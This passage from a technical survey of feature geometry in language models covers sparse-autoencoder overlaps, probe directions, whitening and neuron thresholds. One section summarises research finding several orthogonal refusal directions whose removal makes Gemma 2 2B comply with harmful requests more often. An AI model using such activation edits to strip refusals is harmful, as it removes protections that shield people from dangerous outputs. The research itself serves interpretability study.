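In an SAE with 9,216 latents trained on the computer science abstracts, O'Neill and colleagues found a mean overlap of 0.57 (an angle of about 55 degrees) between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent. Unrelated vectors would have an overlap of about 0.03 in magnitude, so the encoder vectors still resemble their decoder vectors on average. But the two were parallel before training, so training reduced their overlap from 1. The latents with the closest neighbours tended to have lower overlaps, as one would expect if training adjusts their encoder vectors to reduce interference.

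This correlation was slight, so close neighbours cannot be the main reason for the low average. A single neighbour would need an overlap of 0.82 to reduce the encoder-decoder overlap to 0.57. Many distant latents could together have the same effect, because their combined crosstalk is stronger in some directions than in others. If this crosstalk has covariance Σ, the best linear detector for a latent with decoder vector w points along Σ⁻¹w, which gives less weight to noisy directions. For example, if w lies halfway between two axes and the crosstalk has a variance of 9 along one and 1 along the other, the best detector has a cosine of 0.78 with w, even if no other latent is close to w.

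Zhang and Wang offer another explanation. Activations in a transformer cluster around a large mean vector, so a latent whose encoder vector pointed towards this mean would be active on nearly every input. Encoder vectors therefore stay almost orthogonal to the mean, but decoder vectors don't have to. If the activations' projection onto the mean were constant, a negative bias could subtract it, so the explanation depends on how much this projection varies between inputs. The explanation can't account for the result of O'Neill and colleagues, because they subtracted the mean from their embeddings before training.

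The encoder's corrections were incomplete. If one adds δ times the decoder vector wᵢ to an embedding and encodes the result again, the input to every other latent j changes by δ(vⱼ · wᵢ), where vⱼ is latent j's encoder vector. O'Neill and colleagues observed that strong edits of this kind often activated related latents and changed the embedding's meaning in unintended ways. To correct this, they adjusted all the latents over ten steps, which reduced the error when they switched a latent on but not when they switched one off.

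These results show that the overlap between decoder vectors can overstate the crosstalk in an SAE's own readouts. They are weaker evidence about how language models read features. A text embedding is its model's final output, so no later layer reads it, and search systems usually compare whole embeddings instead of extracting single features. In the residual stream, interference could affect attention heads and neurons more or less than it affects an SAE's encoder.

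### Overlaps created by the dictionary

An SAE's decoder vectors can have large overlaps even if the model's own features are orthogonal. Suppose a model has three orthogonal directions, w for colour, u for red and v for blue. Red passages add w + u to the activation, and blue passages add w + v. An SAE with one latent for each direction uses two active latents per passage, with a total strength of 2. An SAE with one latent along (w + u)/√2 and another along (w + v)/√2 uses only one per passage, with a strength of 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly, but the second is sparser, so training favours it. Its two decoder vectors have an overlap of 0.5.

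This is a simple case of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces or supplements a broad latent with several narrower ones. Dictionaries of different sizes can therefore give different overlaps for the same model. For example, in the astronomy SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues, a general latent for periodicity appeared at all three dictionary sizes. The larger dictionaries added narrower latents, such as one for the almost periodic brightness changes of blazars (a type of active galaxy). The latent for O-type stars did not split. Each dictionary had only one, and its decoder vectors had overlaps above 0.98 between all three sizes.

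Overlap also arises from feature absorption, a problem described by Chanin and colleagues in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. In the example, the SAE might keep a colour latent along w but use only the combined latent for red passages. The two latents' decoder vectors would then have an overlap of 0.71. Zhang and Wang would count this pair as redundant even though the model's directions for colour and red are orthogonal.

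Zhang and Wang describe a different pattern, feature sharding, in which latents with similar decoder vectors are active in different contexts. In the Pythia-160M dictionary, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors had an overlap of 0.74, but their encoder vectors only 0.21. The first was active 316 times in the sample and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding the same amount of either decoder vector to the model's activations raised the score of the token "aim" by similar amounts, 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

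This intervention shows that the two latents write similar information for the model, at least for one token in a small set of prompts. Their overlap therefore reflects a shared property, like the overlap between "run" and "Run". In 21.5% of the close pairs that Zhang and Wang examined, the two latents were active at largely separate positions, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly where the other was, which is compatible with absorption. Most of the close pairs fit neither pattern.

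The training objective helps explain why such pairs persist. If two latents had the same encoder vector and bias, they would always have the same activation. A single latent whose decoder vector was the sum of theirs would then give the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent. Training therefore discourages duplicate encoders, but this pressure does not apply to similar decoder vectors whose latents are active on different inputs.

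### Sparsity and orthogonality settings

The number of latents an SAE can use on each input also affects the directions it learns. Suppose two orthogonal features occur alone and together equally often, always at strength 1, and the SAE can use only one of its two latents at a time. Its best solution is to point one latent along the second feature and tilt the other 32 degrees from the first feature towards the second. The tilted latent can represent both the first feature alone and the two together, with some error in each case. The two decoder vectors have an overlap of 0.53.

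If the SAE could use two latents at once, it could reconstruct every input exactly with orthogonal decoder vectors. It could also do so with two vectors more than 90 degrees apart, provided that positive combinations of them could produce both features. Too strict a limit on the number of active latents can therefore force unrelated features into one latent, and too loose a limit leaves the directions underdetermined.

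O'Neill and colleagues found that, with 16 active latents, over 1,100 of the 3,072 latents in their smallest dictionary had counterparts with overlaps above 0.95 in both larger dictionaries. The number dropped sharply as they allowed more latents to be active at once, so one can't attribute a dictionary's geometry to the model without considering the dictionary's sparsity setting. Agreement between dictionaries also does not prove that their directions are correct, since they could learn the same common combinations of features.

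Researchers can also encourage orthogonality directly. Lee and colleagues report Till's argument that SAEs may miss the true features unless their decoder vectors are nearly orthogonal, because there are infinitely many ways to decompose an activation. In the colour example, a penalty on overlap would favour the three correct directions over the combined ones, but it would also separate directions that do overlap in the model. If a model had two feature directions 60 degrees apart, an SAE could place its latents 90 degrees apart by turning each 15 degrees outwards. It would lose only 7% of a feature's squared strength with one latent active, and could reconstruct either feature exactly with both active.

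Lee and colleagues' SAE encourages orthogonality less directly. It penalises the difference between the activation's length and the length of the vector of latent strengths. According to the equation they use for their test, this pushes the total overlap between active latents towards zero, but large overlaps of opposite sign can still cancel. Their SAE reconstructed activations better than comparable TopK SAEs on two of the three GPT-2 small layers they examined. SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations well under different pressures on overlap, and low overlaps after such training may reflect the penalty more than the language model.

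### Different seeds and training texts

The learned directions also depend on the random starting values. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs with different starting values learned substantially different sets of latents from the same model and data. A close pair in one dictionary may therefore not exist in another, which weakens claims about individual neighbours. The distribution of overlaps could still be the same in both, but that would not show that the overlaps came from the model, because the training procedure might produce them each time.

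O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby instead varied the training text. They trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 using about 195,000 medical questions, and compared them with SAEs trained on the same layer using general text. On medical text, the specialised SAEs explained up to 20% more variance, and they included latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The two sets of SAEs had latents for different properties, so the overlaps between their decoder vectors would describe different samples of the model's features.

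Even a very large dictionary captures only some of a model's features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues had latents for only about 60% of them. If the missing boroughs have directions close to those of the others, the dictionary contains fewer close neighbours than the model does. If the SAE has merged several boroughs into one latent, or split one borough into several latents, the measured overlaps could be too high or too low.

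### Random dictionaries as controls

Comparing a dictionary with one whose decoder vectors are random shows which results don't require learned directions. The nearly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are built so that their decoder vectors overlap almost as random vectors would, but they score close to fully trained SAEs on standard evaluations. A high score therefore cannot show that the nearly orthogonal directions in an ordinary dictionary are the model's own feature directions. Pairs of decoder vectors that point in similar directions are more informative because random directions would almost never produce them, but feature splitting and absorption can also produce them.

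A related problem affects the controls used by Li and colleagues, who shuffled their group labels or replaced the trained decoder vectors with random ones, but kept the trained SAE's record of which latents were active together. Both changes break any connection between a latent's direction and its activity. But some connection is inevitable when encoder and decoder vectors resemble each other, because latents with similar directions respond to similar activations. The tests therefore show that the connection exists, but not that the model arranged its features to create it.

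Even random latents could reproduce part of the result. Suppose the activations vary mainly along one axis, with code at one end and prose at the other. A latent with a random direction has a small component along this axis, and if that component points towards code, the latent will be active on code more often. Grouping latents by activity would then roughly separate those that point towards code from those that point towards prose. A linear classifier could recover these groups from the untrained decoder vectors because of how the activations vary, even though the latents have no arrangement of their own.

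A stricter control would keep the decoder vectors random, train only the encoder, and repeat the whole analysis with the new record of activity. It would also be useful to train an SAE on an untrained transformer. The same tokens would still occur together in code or in prose, so any clusters in this SAE would come from the text and architecture, not from anything the model learned. If the trained model's clusters were no stronger, they would be poor evidence that training arranged its features by meaning.

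## Probe and concept directions

A researcher chooses the concept for a probe direction in advance, so the direction is not subject to the splitting and absorption that can affect SAE latents. The measured overlaps between probe directions depend instead on the number of labelled texts, what else differs between the labelled groups, and how unevenly the activations vary across directions.

### Sampling error

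Suppose a researcher takes the difference of means between n texts that express a concept and n that do not. The result is the true difference δ plus a sampling error. The mean squared length of the error is 2T/n, where T is the total variance of the activations within a group. Two estimates of the same direction from separate texts then have an overlap of about

r = |δ|² / (|δ|² + 2T/n),

which is the reliability of the estimate. If the activations have variance 1 in each of 768 dimensions and δ has length 3, the reliability is 0.37 with 100 texts per group and 0.85 with 1,000. For two different concepts, the measured overlap is roughly the true overlap times the geometric mean of their reliabilities. With 100 texts per group, a true overlap of 0.5 would appear as about 0.18.

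Small samples make directions look more orthogonal than they are. Low overlap between probe directions is therefore weak evidence of near-orthogonality unless re-estimating each direction from new texts gives a similar result.

Sharing texts between probes increases the cosine similarity between their directions. Suppose a researcher finds directions for two personas by subtracting the mean activation on the same neutral texts from the mean activation on each persona's texts. If the three means are orthogonal vectors of equal length, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both differences contain the neutral mean. A baseline with shuffled labels accounts for this only if the shuffled probes also share a group of texts.

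### Correlated labels

Adding more texts does not remove the overlap caused by correlated labels. Let a and b be orthogonal feature directions of length 1, each active in half of the texts. If b is active in 80% of the texts with a and in 20% of those without it, the difference of means is a + 0.6b for the first concept and 0.6a + b for the second. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.88. In a balanced data set, where all four combinations of the two features are equally common, it would be zero.

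A linear classifier can avoid the error in this example because a alone separates the groups perfectly. But when the signal along a is noisy, the classifier will also use b as additional evidence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A probe for French could then include part of the direction for male.

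The position at which researchers read the activation can also introduce a correlation. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared true and false sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini read the activations at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer, so the difference between activations reflected which word appeared as well as whether the sentence was true. A truth direction then separated true from false sentences slightly better than chance even at the embedding layer, before the model had computed anything. The probability that a true sentence scored higher than a false one was 0.534 on average across six models, where chance is 0.5.

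### One dominant dimension

An uneven covariance makes these errors larger. Suppose activations have three dimensions with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 30. Concept A shifts the mean by 1 along the first dimension, and concept B shifts it by 1 along the second. Neither has any effect on the third. With 200 texts per group, the difference of means has a standard error of 30 × √(2/200) = 3 along the third dimension. An ordinary sampling error could therefore produce the estimates

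A: (1, 0, 3) and B: (0, 1, 3).

The two directions have an overlap of 0.9, although the concepts are unrelated. If the error in B had the opposite sign, the overlap would be −0.9. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1), which have an overlap of 0.01.

A systematic difference between the groups, such as text length, would have the same effect if it shifted the dominant dimension. The effective dimension of the activations, rather than d, therefore sets the random baseline for differences of means. Rescaling removes the problem from the example, but it also changes the geometry, so preferring the rescaled overlaps requires a reason.

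### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues derive such a reason from the output layer. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because one word cannot be both French and Russian.

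Each concept has two directions in their account. The token direction g is the common direction of differences such as "queen" minus "king" in the unembedding matrix. The steering direction s is one that a researcher can add to the final activation to make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting separable concepts. For separable concepts W and Z, these definitions imply

s_W · g_W > 0 and s_W · g_Z = 0.

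The products are between a vector that writes and a vector that reads, so they measure interference directly. The overlap between g_W and g_Z is a different quantity. Training does not determine it, because an invertible map can change the cosines without changing any prediction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

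A causal inner product replaces the dot product with gᵀMg′, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix that makes the token directions of any two separable concepts orthogonal. If such a matrix exists, and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, then multiplying the token direction g_W of a concept W by M gives the steering direction of W. Orthogonality is part of the definition, so experiments can only test whether a particular M achieves it.

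To find M, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If a token chosen uniformly at random turns out to be French, for example, that says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The assumption means that s_WᵀCs_Z = 0, and substituting s = Mg gives

g_Wᵀ M C M g_Z = 0.

Choosing M = C⁻¹ reduces the left side to g_WᵀMg_Z, which is the causal inner product itself, so the two requirements become the same. Other choices would also work, because orthogonality between d concepts imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on a symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which leaves d of them undetermined. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for fixing these and take C⁻¹ for simplicity.

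The causal inner product of x and y is xᵀC⁻¹y, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This is the same as multiplying both vectors by C^(−1/2) and then taking their ordinary dot product. The multiplication whitens the unembedding vectors, which means it gives them equal variance in every direction.

### Overlaps between unrelated concepts

Park and colleagues estimated 27 concept directions in LLaMA-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each concept, such as male-to-female, singular-to-plural or country-to-capital, they averaged the differences over 4 to 63 word pairs. Most of the directions were nearly orthogonal to each other under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mainly among related concepts, such as verb forms or language pairs.

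The directions for most separable concepts in LLaMA-2-7B were also nearly orthogonal by ordinary cosine, which surprised Park and colleagues. The main exception was the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many others until they whitened the vectors. In Gemma-2B, ordinary cosines did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin of the space may matter in Gemma because it uses one matrix for input and output. An uneven covariance is a more likely explanation, because concept directions are differences between token vectors, and a shift shared by all tokens cancels in those differences.

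The comparison lacks a baseline. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have overlaps with a standard deviation of 0.016, so one would expect even concepts with no relation to the model's geometry to be nearly orthogonal. Some of the exceptions could also result from how the directions are calculated. If every word had its own random vector, the directions from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" would still have an overlap of about 0.5, because both subtract the vector for "accept".

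The languages are harder to explain this way. The English-to-French direction overlapped with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, but hardly with German-to-Spanish. Unless the lists share many words, French words in general must have a component in common.

Another test by Park and colleagues provides better evidence that the directions are real, because random token vectors would not pass it. They held out one word pair at a time, estimated the concept direction from the rest, and checked whether the held-out pair pointed the same way. For every concept except thing-to-part, the held-out pairs aligned with the direction much more closely than 100,000 random word pairs did.

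### Hierarchies and made-up categories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. Ideally, a category's vector has the same positive dot product with every token in the category and zero with all others. If mammals are a kind of animal, the theory predicts that

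animal · (mammal − animal) = 0,

where each word stands for its category's whitened vector. The two vectors themselves are not orthogonal. The part that distinguishes mammals from animals in general is orthogonal to the part that all animals share. Park and colleagues reported support for such relations in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, using more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

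Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces these results for almost any categories. They reran the published code on three kinds of data for which the theory should not hold:

- Emotion words, in which the vectors for joy clustered around zero on the axis for sadness, though Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to have negative values.
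- Five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, with members such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", which showed the same orthogonality as the animals.
- Real animal categories with a random, untrained unembedding matrix, which again gave the same pattern.

The test with emotions is the least convincing. Joy and sadness share many properties, so it is not clear that their vectors should point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories and the random matrix are much stronger evidence, because neither contains any hierarchy that a model could have learned.

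Golechha and colleagues make a similar point about another result, that the vectors of sibling categories form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Random vectors in high dimensions would almost always do the same, because one would almost never fall inside the shape formed by the others.

### Why whitening produces orthogonality

The argument depends on whether the number of tokens, N, exceeds the number of dimensions, d. Golechha and colleagues work with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, but the argument is shorter with the Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between token vectors. If the token vectors are the rows of an N × d matrix X, its singular value decomposition is X = USRᵀ, where S contains the singular values and the columns of U and R are orthonormal. Whitening makes all the nonzero singular values equal, so the Gram matrix becomes UUᵀ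 up to a constant factor.

**N is at most d.** If the token vectors are linearly independent, U is a square orthogonal matrix and UUᵀ is the identity. Every token is then exactly orthogonal to every other, whatever the original vectors were. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and call a on its own a "lant". With whitened token vectors of length 1, the vector for blegg is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for lant is a. Then

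blegg · lant = 1/3 and blegg · blegg = 1/3,

so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, exactly as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. The same cancellation occurs for any category and any part of it. Centring the vectors first lowers every entry of the table by 1/N, including those on the diagonal, so the tokens are no longer quite orthogonal. The category relations still hold, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

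**When N is greater than d**, as in real models, the token vectors can't all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that they will be nearly orthogonal, because overlaps between random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is a heuristic, since whitened token vectors are not random. The Gram matrix UUᵀ supports a firmer claim about the average overlap. It has d eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the whitened vectors form a tight frame. If their lengths are similar, their root-mean-square overlap is close to the smallest possible value, which is 0.0146 for a model of LLaMA-2-7B's size. This holds for any unembedding matrix of full rank.

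Whitening sets the average squared overlap between directions but not the overlap of each pair, so two spellings of one word can still be close afterward. Near-orthogonality between most concepts is therefore not evidence about training, though exceptions such as the group of language directions can be.

A commenter on the forum version of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raised a different objection to the original experiment. The mammal tokens helped determine both the animal and mammal axes, so they would score highly on both regardless. The nonsense categories have the same problem, which may explain why their plots look so similar. Estimating the axes from half the words and plotting the other half would be a better test, since the held-out words should not score highly on a nonsense category's axis. Park and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

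The objection applies to the evidence for hierarchical orthogonality, but does not show that models lack hierarchical structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that successive principal components of word vectors separate WordNet categories from broad to narrow. It predicts this order from how often words appear near one another, and finds the same order in language models. It concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not involve exactly orthogonal concept directions.

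All these results concern single tokens at the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method cannot handle a relation such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, because the name takes several tokens. It studies such hierarchies in the intermediate layers instead.

### Truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences

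Truth directions in the intermediate layers can overlap to a degree that chance does not easily explain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini computed one direction as the difference of means between true and false affirmative sentences, and another as the difference of means between true and false negated sentences. At layer 14, the two directions had an overlap of −0.415.

The model has 1,536 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between isotropic random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.026. Even if the activations had an effective dimension of only 60, the standard deviation would be 0.13, and −0.415 would still be more than three standard deviations from zero. The directions' performance on held-out facts supports the geometric result. Along the affirmative direction, true affirmative sentences scored higher than false ones 98% of the time, but true negated sentences scored higher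 than false ones only 8% of the time.

A simple model can account for this if truth adds a component of length p along a general direction and a component of length q along an orthogonal direction that changes sign under negation. The overlap between the two truth directions is then (p² − q²)/(p² + q²). An overlap of −0.415 would mean that the general component has 29% of the squared length and the component that changes sign has 71%. The sum of the two truth directions isolates the general component, and it ranked negated sentences correctly 95% of the time.

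An extraction method can also pick up the larger component instead of general truth. Vicidomini took pairs of both kinds together and computed the direction along which their differences were largest. At layer 15, this direction had an overlap of 0.96 with the component that changes sign and only 0.16 with general truth. A researcher who called it "the truth direction" and measured its overlap with other concepts would mostly be measuring how much the sign-changing component overlaps with them.

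Vicidomini also estimated truth directions for separate categories of fact in 14 models and compared how the directions were arranged in each model. The arrangements agreed to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with a mean agreement of 0.80 after correction for the reliability of each model's directions. At the embedding layer, the overlaps between directions were all identical, so there was no arrangement to compare. Because sampling errors would not agree between models, the agreement suggests that the overlaps reflect something the models learned, or at least something common to the sentences they processed.

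### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Directional ablation removes a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, giving h − (v · h)v. If r is orthogonal to v, the edit doesn't change r · h at that point in the model, but it can still change the readout along r in later layers. For example, suppose r also has length 1, r · h = 1, v · h = 2, and the next layer adds 0.5(v · h)r to the residual stream. The readout along r then rises to 2 without the ablation but stays at 1 with it.

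Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that two orthogonal directions controlling whether a model refuses a request can still affect each other. They computed the first direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They used gradient descent to train a second direction, orthogonal to the first, so that removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. On 128 harmful instructions, they measured the cosine between the activations and each direction at every layer. Removing either direction reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

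This reduction must come from later layers that read one direction and write along the other. The use of cosines does not explain it, because removing part of an activation shortens it, which by itself would raise its cosine with an orthogonal direction. The reduction need not be crosstalk, since the model may have learned to use one direction to compute the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer considered. They penalized such changes in the training objective and found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made the model comply more often, and removing four or more made it comply more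 often than removing only the difference of means. The condition covers only the last token of harmful prompts, so the directions could still affect each other at other tokens or on other prompts.

Wollschläger and colleagues required the directions in this experiment to be orthogonal, so the zero overlaps don't show how models arrange their features. The experiment does show that orthogonal directions can have the same function. In every model they tested, the researchers found sets of up to five mutually orthogonal directions in which each direction, and every positive combination of them, controlled refusal.

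The steering directions of Park and colleagues avoid the problem of later layers because they act on the final activation, which goes only to the unembedding matrix. In earlier layers, testing whether two directions are independent requires an intervention.

### Features with several dimensions

If one property occupies several directions, pairwise overlaps no longer measure how well separated it is from others. Engels and colleagues instead compare whole subspaces, calling two subspaces δ-orthogonal if every unit vector in one has an overlap of at most δ, in absolute value, with every unit vector in the other. Given orthonormal bases, the smallest such δ is the largest singular value of the matrix of overlaps between the bases.

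Requiring two planes to be nearly orthogonal is stricter than requiring small overlaps between their basis vectors. If two planes have orthonormal bases in which all four overlaps are 0.1, the largest overlap between the planes is 0.2. The random baseline is also higher for planes than for single directions. In 768 dimensions, the largest overlap between two random planes averages 0.064, compared with 0.029 for the absolute overlap between two random directions.

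Overlaps can be even more misleading when the known vectors within a feature are close together. For example, w₁ = (0.995, 0.1) and w₂ = (0.995, −0.1) have an overlap of 0.98. A third vector, x = (0, 1), has overlaps of only 0.1 and −0.1 with them, yet lies entirely in the plane they span. This affects how Engels and colleagues search for such features. They connect SAE decoder vectors whose cosine exceeds a threshold, treat each connected group as a subspace, and describe the subspaces as approximately orthogonal up to that threshold, but low overlaps between individual vectors do not guarantee that the subspaces are close to orthogonal.

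Engels and colleagues' version of the superposition hypothesis limits overlap between features, but not between directions within one feature. The weekday directions, which lie on a circle within a single feature, therefore don't violate near-orthogonality. This version needs a rule for what counts as one feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together.

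Whether the parts are independent depends on the text as well as the model. In the simple model of truth above, one coordinate gives the truth value and the other gives the truth value with its sign reversed for negated sentences. If all four kinds of sentence (true or false, affirmative or negated) are equally common, the two coordinates are independent, and truth splits into two orthogonal one-dimensional features. If instead 80% of the sentences are affirmative, and half of the affirmative and half of the negated sentences are true, the two coordinates have the same sign 80% of the time rather than half the time. They are then no longer independent, even though the model's truth directions are the same.

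## Negative biases, thresholds and responses to small perturbations

Crosstalk does little harm if the component that reads a feature doesn't respond to small inputs. The ReLU autoencoders did this with negative biases, and researchers have looked for signs of similar filtering in language models. Some have examined the weights and biases of neurons. Others have changed activations and measured the effect on the output. If the model filters crosstalk, small changes should have little effect and large changes should have a large one.

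### Weights and biases in Pythia

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined every feed-forward neuron in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each neuron computes GELU(w · x + b), where x is the normalised residual stream, w is the neuron's input weight vector and b is its bias. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU, so a negative bias weakens crosstalk but doesn't block it. Raising w · x from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by 0.054 if the bias is 0, but by only 0.007 if the bias is −1.

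Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector. A strongly negative product indicates a long weight vector and a negative bias, the combination that toy models use to reduce crosstalk. The products were strikingly more negative in the early layers than in the others. From this, they infer that roughly the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use much more superposition than the rest.

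They expected this because early neurons seem to recognise combinations of tokens such as "social security", and there are far more combinations than neurons. Only one two-token combination can end at a given token, so these features never occur together. A threshold suits such features because, in the toy models, it worked best when only one feature was active.

### A construction with long weights and a negative bias

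To show why superposition would produce this pattern, Gurnee and colleagues store N features in two dimensions. Exactly one feature is active at a time, with strength 1. Their vectors all have length α and spread evenly around a circle, and the readout of feature j is ReLU(wⱼ · h + b). Before the ReLU, the active feature's readout is α² + b, and that of its nearest neighbours is α² cos(2π/N) + b. Setting the first to 1 and the second to 0 gives

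α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/N)) and b = −cos(2π/N) / (1 − cos(2π/N)).

All the other features are further round the circle, so their readouts are negative and the ReLU sets them to 0. The network therefore recovers the active feature exactly, no matter how many features share the plane.

| Features | Vector length | Bias | Bias × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
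| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.7 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

The formula Gurnee and colleagues print for the product omits the length and gives only the bias. With the length included, the product still falls steadily as N grows, so their conclusion holds.

The construction is extremely fragile when N is large. With 100 features, two neighbours active together would each have a readout of 507 instead of 1. An error of 1% of the activation's length could change a readout by 5. A trained model could not pack features this tightly, but the same mechanism could work with smaller overlaps in more dimensions.

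### Other causes of the same pattern

Gurnee and colleagues warn that factors other than superposition could explain the weights they observed. Their construction deals with how features are stored in the residual stream and gives each feature its own neuron, so it applies only by analogy to neurons that several features share. They add that models might handle some kinds of interference in ways that hardly affect the biases.

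Their own account of what neurons do leads to a rival explanation for the negative biases. To detect "social security", a neuron has to respond when both words are present but not when only one is. If x and y are 1 when the respective words are present and 0 otherwise, ReLU(x + y − 1) does this. The neuron needs the bias of −1 even if the two words have orthogonal directions and there is no crosstalk. Early layers that detect many word combinations would therefore have negative biases with or without superposition.

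The product also depends on how the neuron's weights are scaled. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights quadruples the product, but leaves the neuron's contribution to the model unchanged (or approximately unchanged, for GELU). This rescaling does not affect the ratio of bias to weight length. In the circle, that ratio falls from −0.37 for five features to −22.5 for 100, so one could use it to test the same prediction without the result depending on scale.

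The bias parameter also does not always give a neuron's whole threshold. In Pythia, the normalisation step before the neurons adds a learned offset β to its output, so the effective bias is b + w · β. A more direct test would move the effective biases towards zero and record what the neurons start responding to. A neuron that combines two words would start responding to either word alone, while one that filters crosstalk would start responding to unrelated text whose features overlap with its own.

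### Thresholds without bias terms

Llama, OLMo and Qwen2 models have no biases in their feed-forward layers, so the product that Gurnee and colleagues calculated would be zero for every neuron. These models could still have thresholds.

A constant component of the activations can replace a bias. Suppose every activation vector h has a component of 10 along a unit vector c. A neuron with input weights v − 0.05c then receives v · h − 0.5, the same as a neuron with input weights v and a bias of −0.5. Models seem to have such components, since the activations in some layers nearly all point the same way. Projecting neurons' input weights onto the mean activation would show whether they use it as a bias.

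Normalisation can keep a fixed threshold in proportion to the crosstalk. Suppose k features with nearly orthogonal directions in d dimensions are active at strength 1, so that the activation has length √k and the readout of an absent feature has standard deviation √(k/d). RMSNorm, which Qwen2 uses, rescales the activation to length √d before applying learned gains. This multiplies every readout by √(d/k), so the crosstalk has standard deviation 1 for any k. The readout of an active feature becomes √(d/k), which in 768 dimensions is 12.4 for k = 5 and 3.9 for k = 50. A bias of −3 after normalisation would therefore set the threshold three standard deviations above zero crosstalk for any k.

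The toy autoencoders had no such adjustment, and their fixed biases suited only one level of activity. The adjustment weakens if a constant component makes up most of the activation's length, because the rescaling then hardly depends on k. A threshold built from a constant component doesn't adjust either, because normalisation rescales the component along with everything else, which keeps the threshold fixed relative to the features' original strengths.

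Gated neurons can weaken crosstalk without any threshold. They read the activation along two vectors, g and u, and output

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If both dot products are 0.1, the output is 0.005. If both are 1, the output is 0.73, which is 139 times as large, although the dot products are only ten times as large. The protection is much weaker if crosstalk affects only one dot product. With g · x = 1 and u · x = 0.1, the output is 0.073.

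Models can also use inhibitory weights, such as the −0.75 in the reading vector for "cat", to cancel a particular interfering feature at any strength. A threshold, by contrast, removes crosstalk from any source as long as the total is small. Inhibitory weights cannot cancel all the crosstalk if there are more features than dimensions.

### Thresholds in sparse autoencoders

SAEs also have thresholds, which researchers can read directly, but these belong to the SAE's dictionary, not to the language model. A JumpReLU latent outputs its input z unchanged if z exceeds a learned threshold θ, and outputs zero otherwise, so it can discard weak inputs without shrinking strong ones. With θ = 0.3, an input of 1 gives an output of 1, while a ReLU with a bias of −0.3 would reduce it to 0.7.

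The usual training objective is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active latent. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 and is orthogonal to those of the other active latents. If its input z contains no crosstalk, using the latent reduces the squared error by z² and adds λ to the penalty, so it lowers the objective only if z is greater than √λ. For λ = 0.09, the best threshold is 0.3, even though there is no crosstalk to filter.

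Crosstalk raises the best threshold further. Suppose an input of size θ is genuine with probability q and pure crosstalk otherwise. Using the latent then reduces the squared error by θ² in the first case and increases it by θ² in the second, an average reduction of (2q − 1)θ². This equals the penalty when

θ = √(λ / (2q − 1)).

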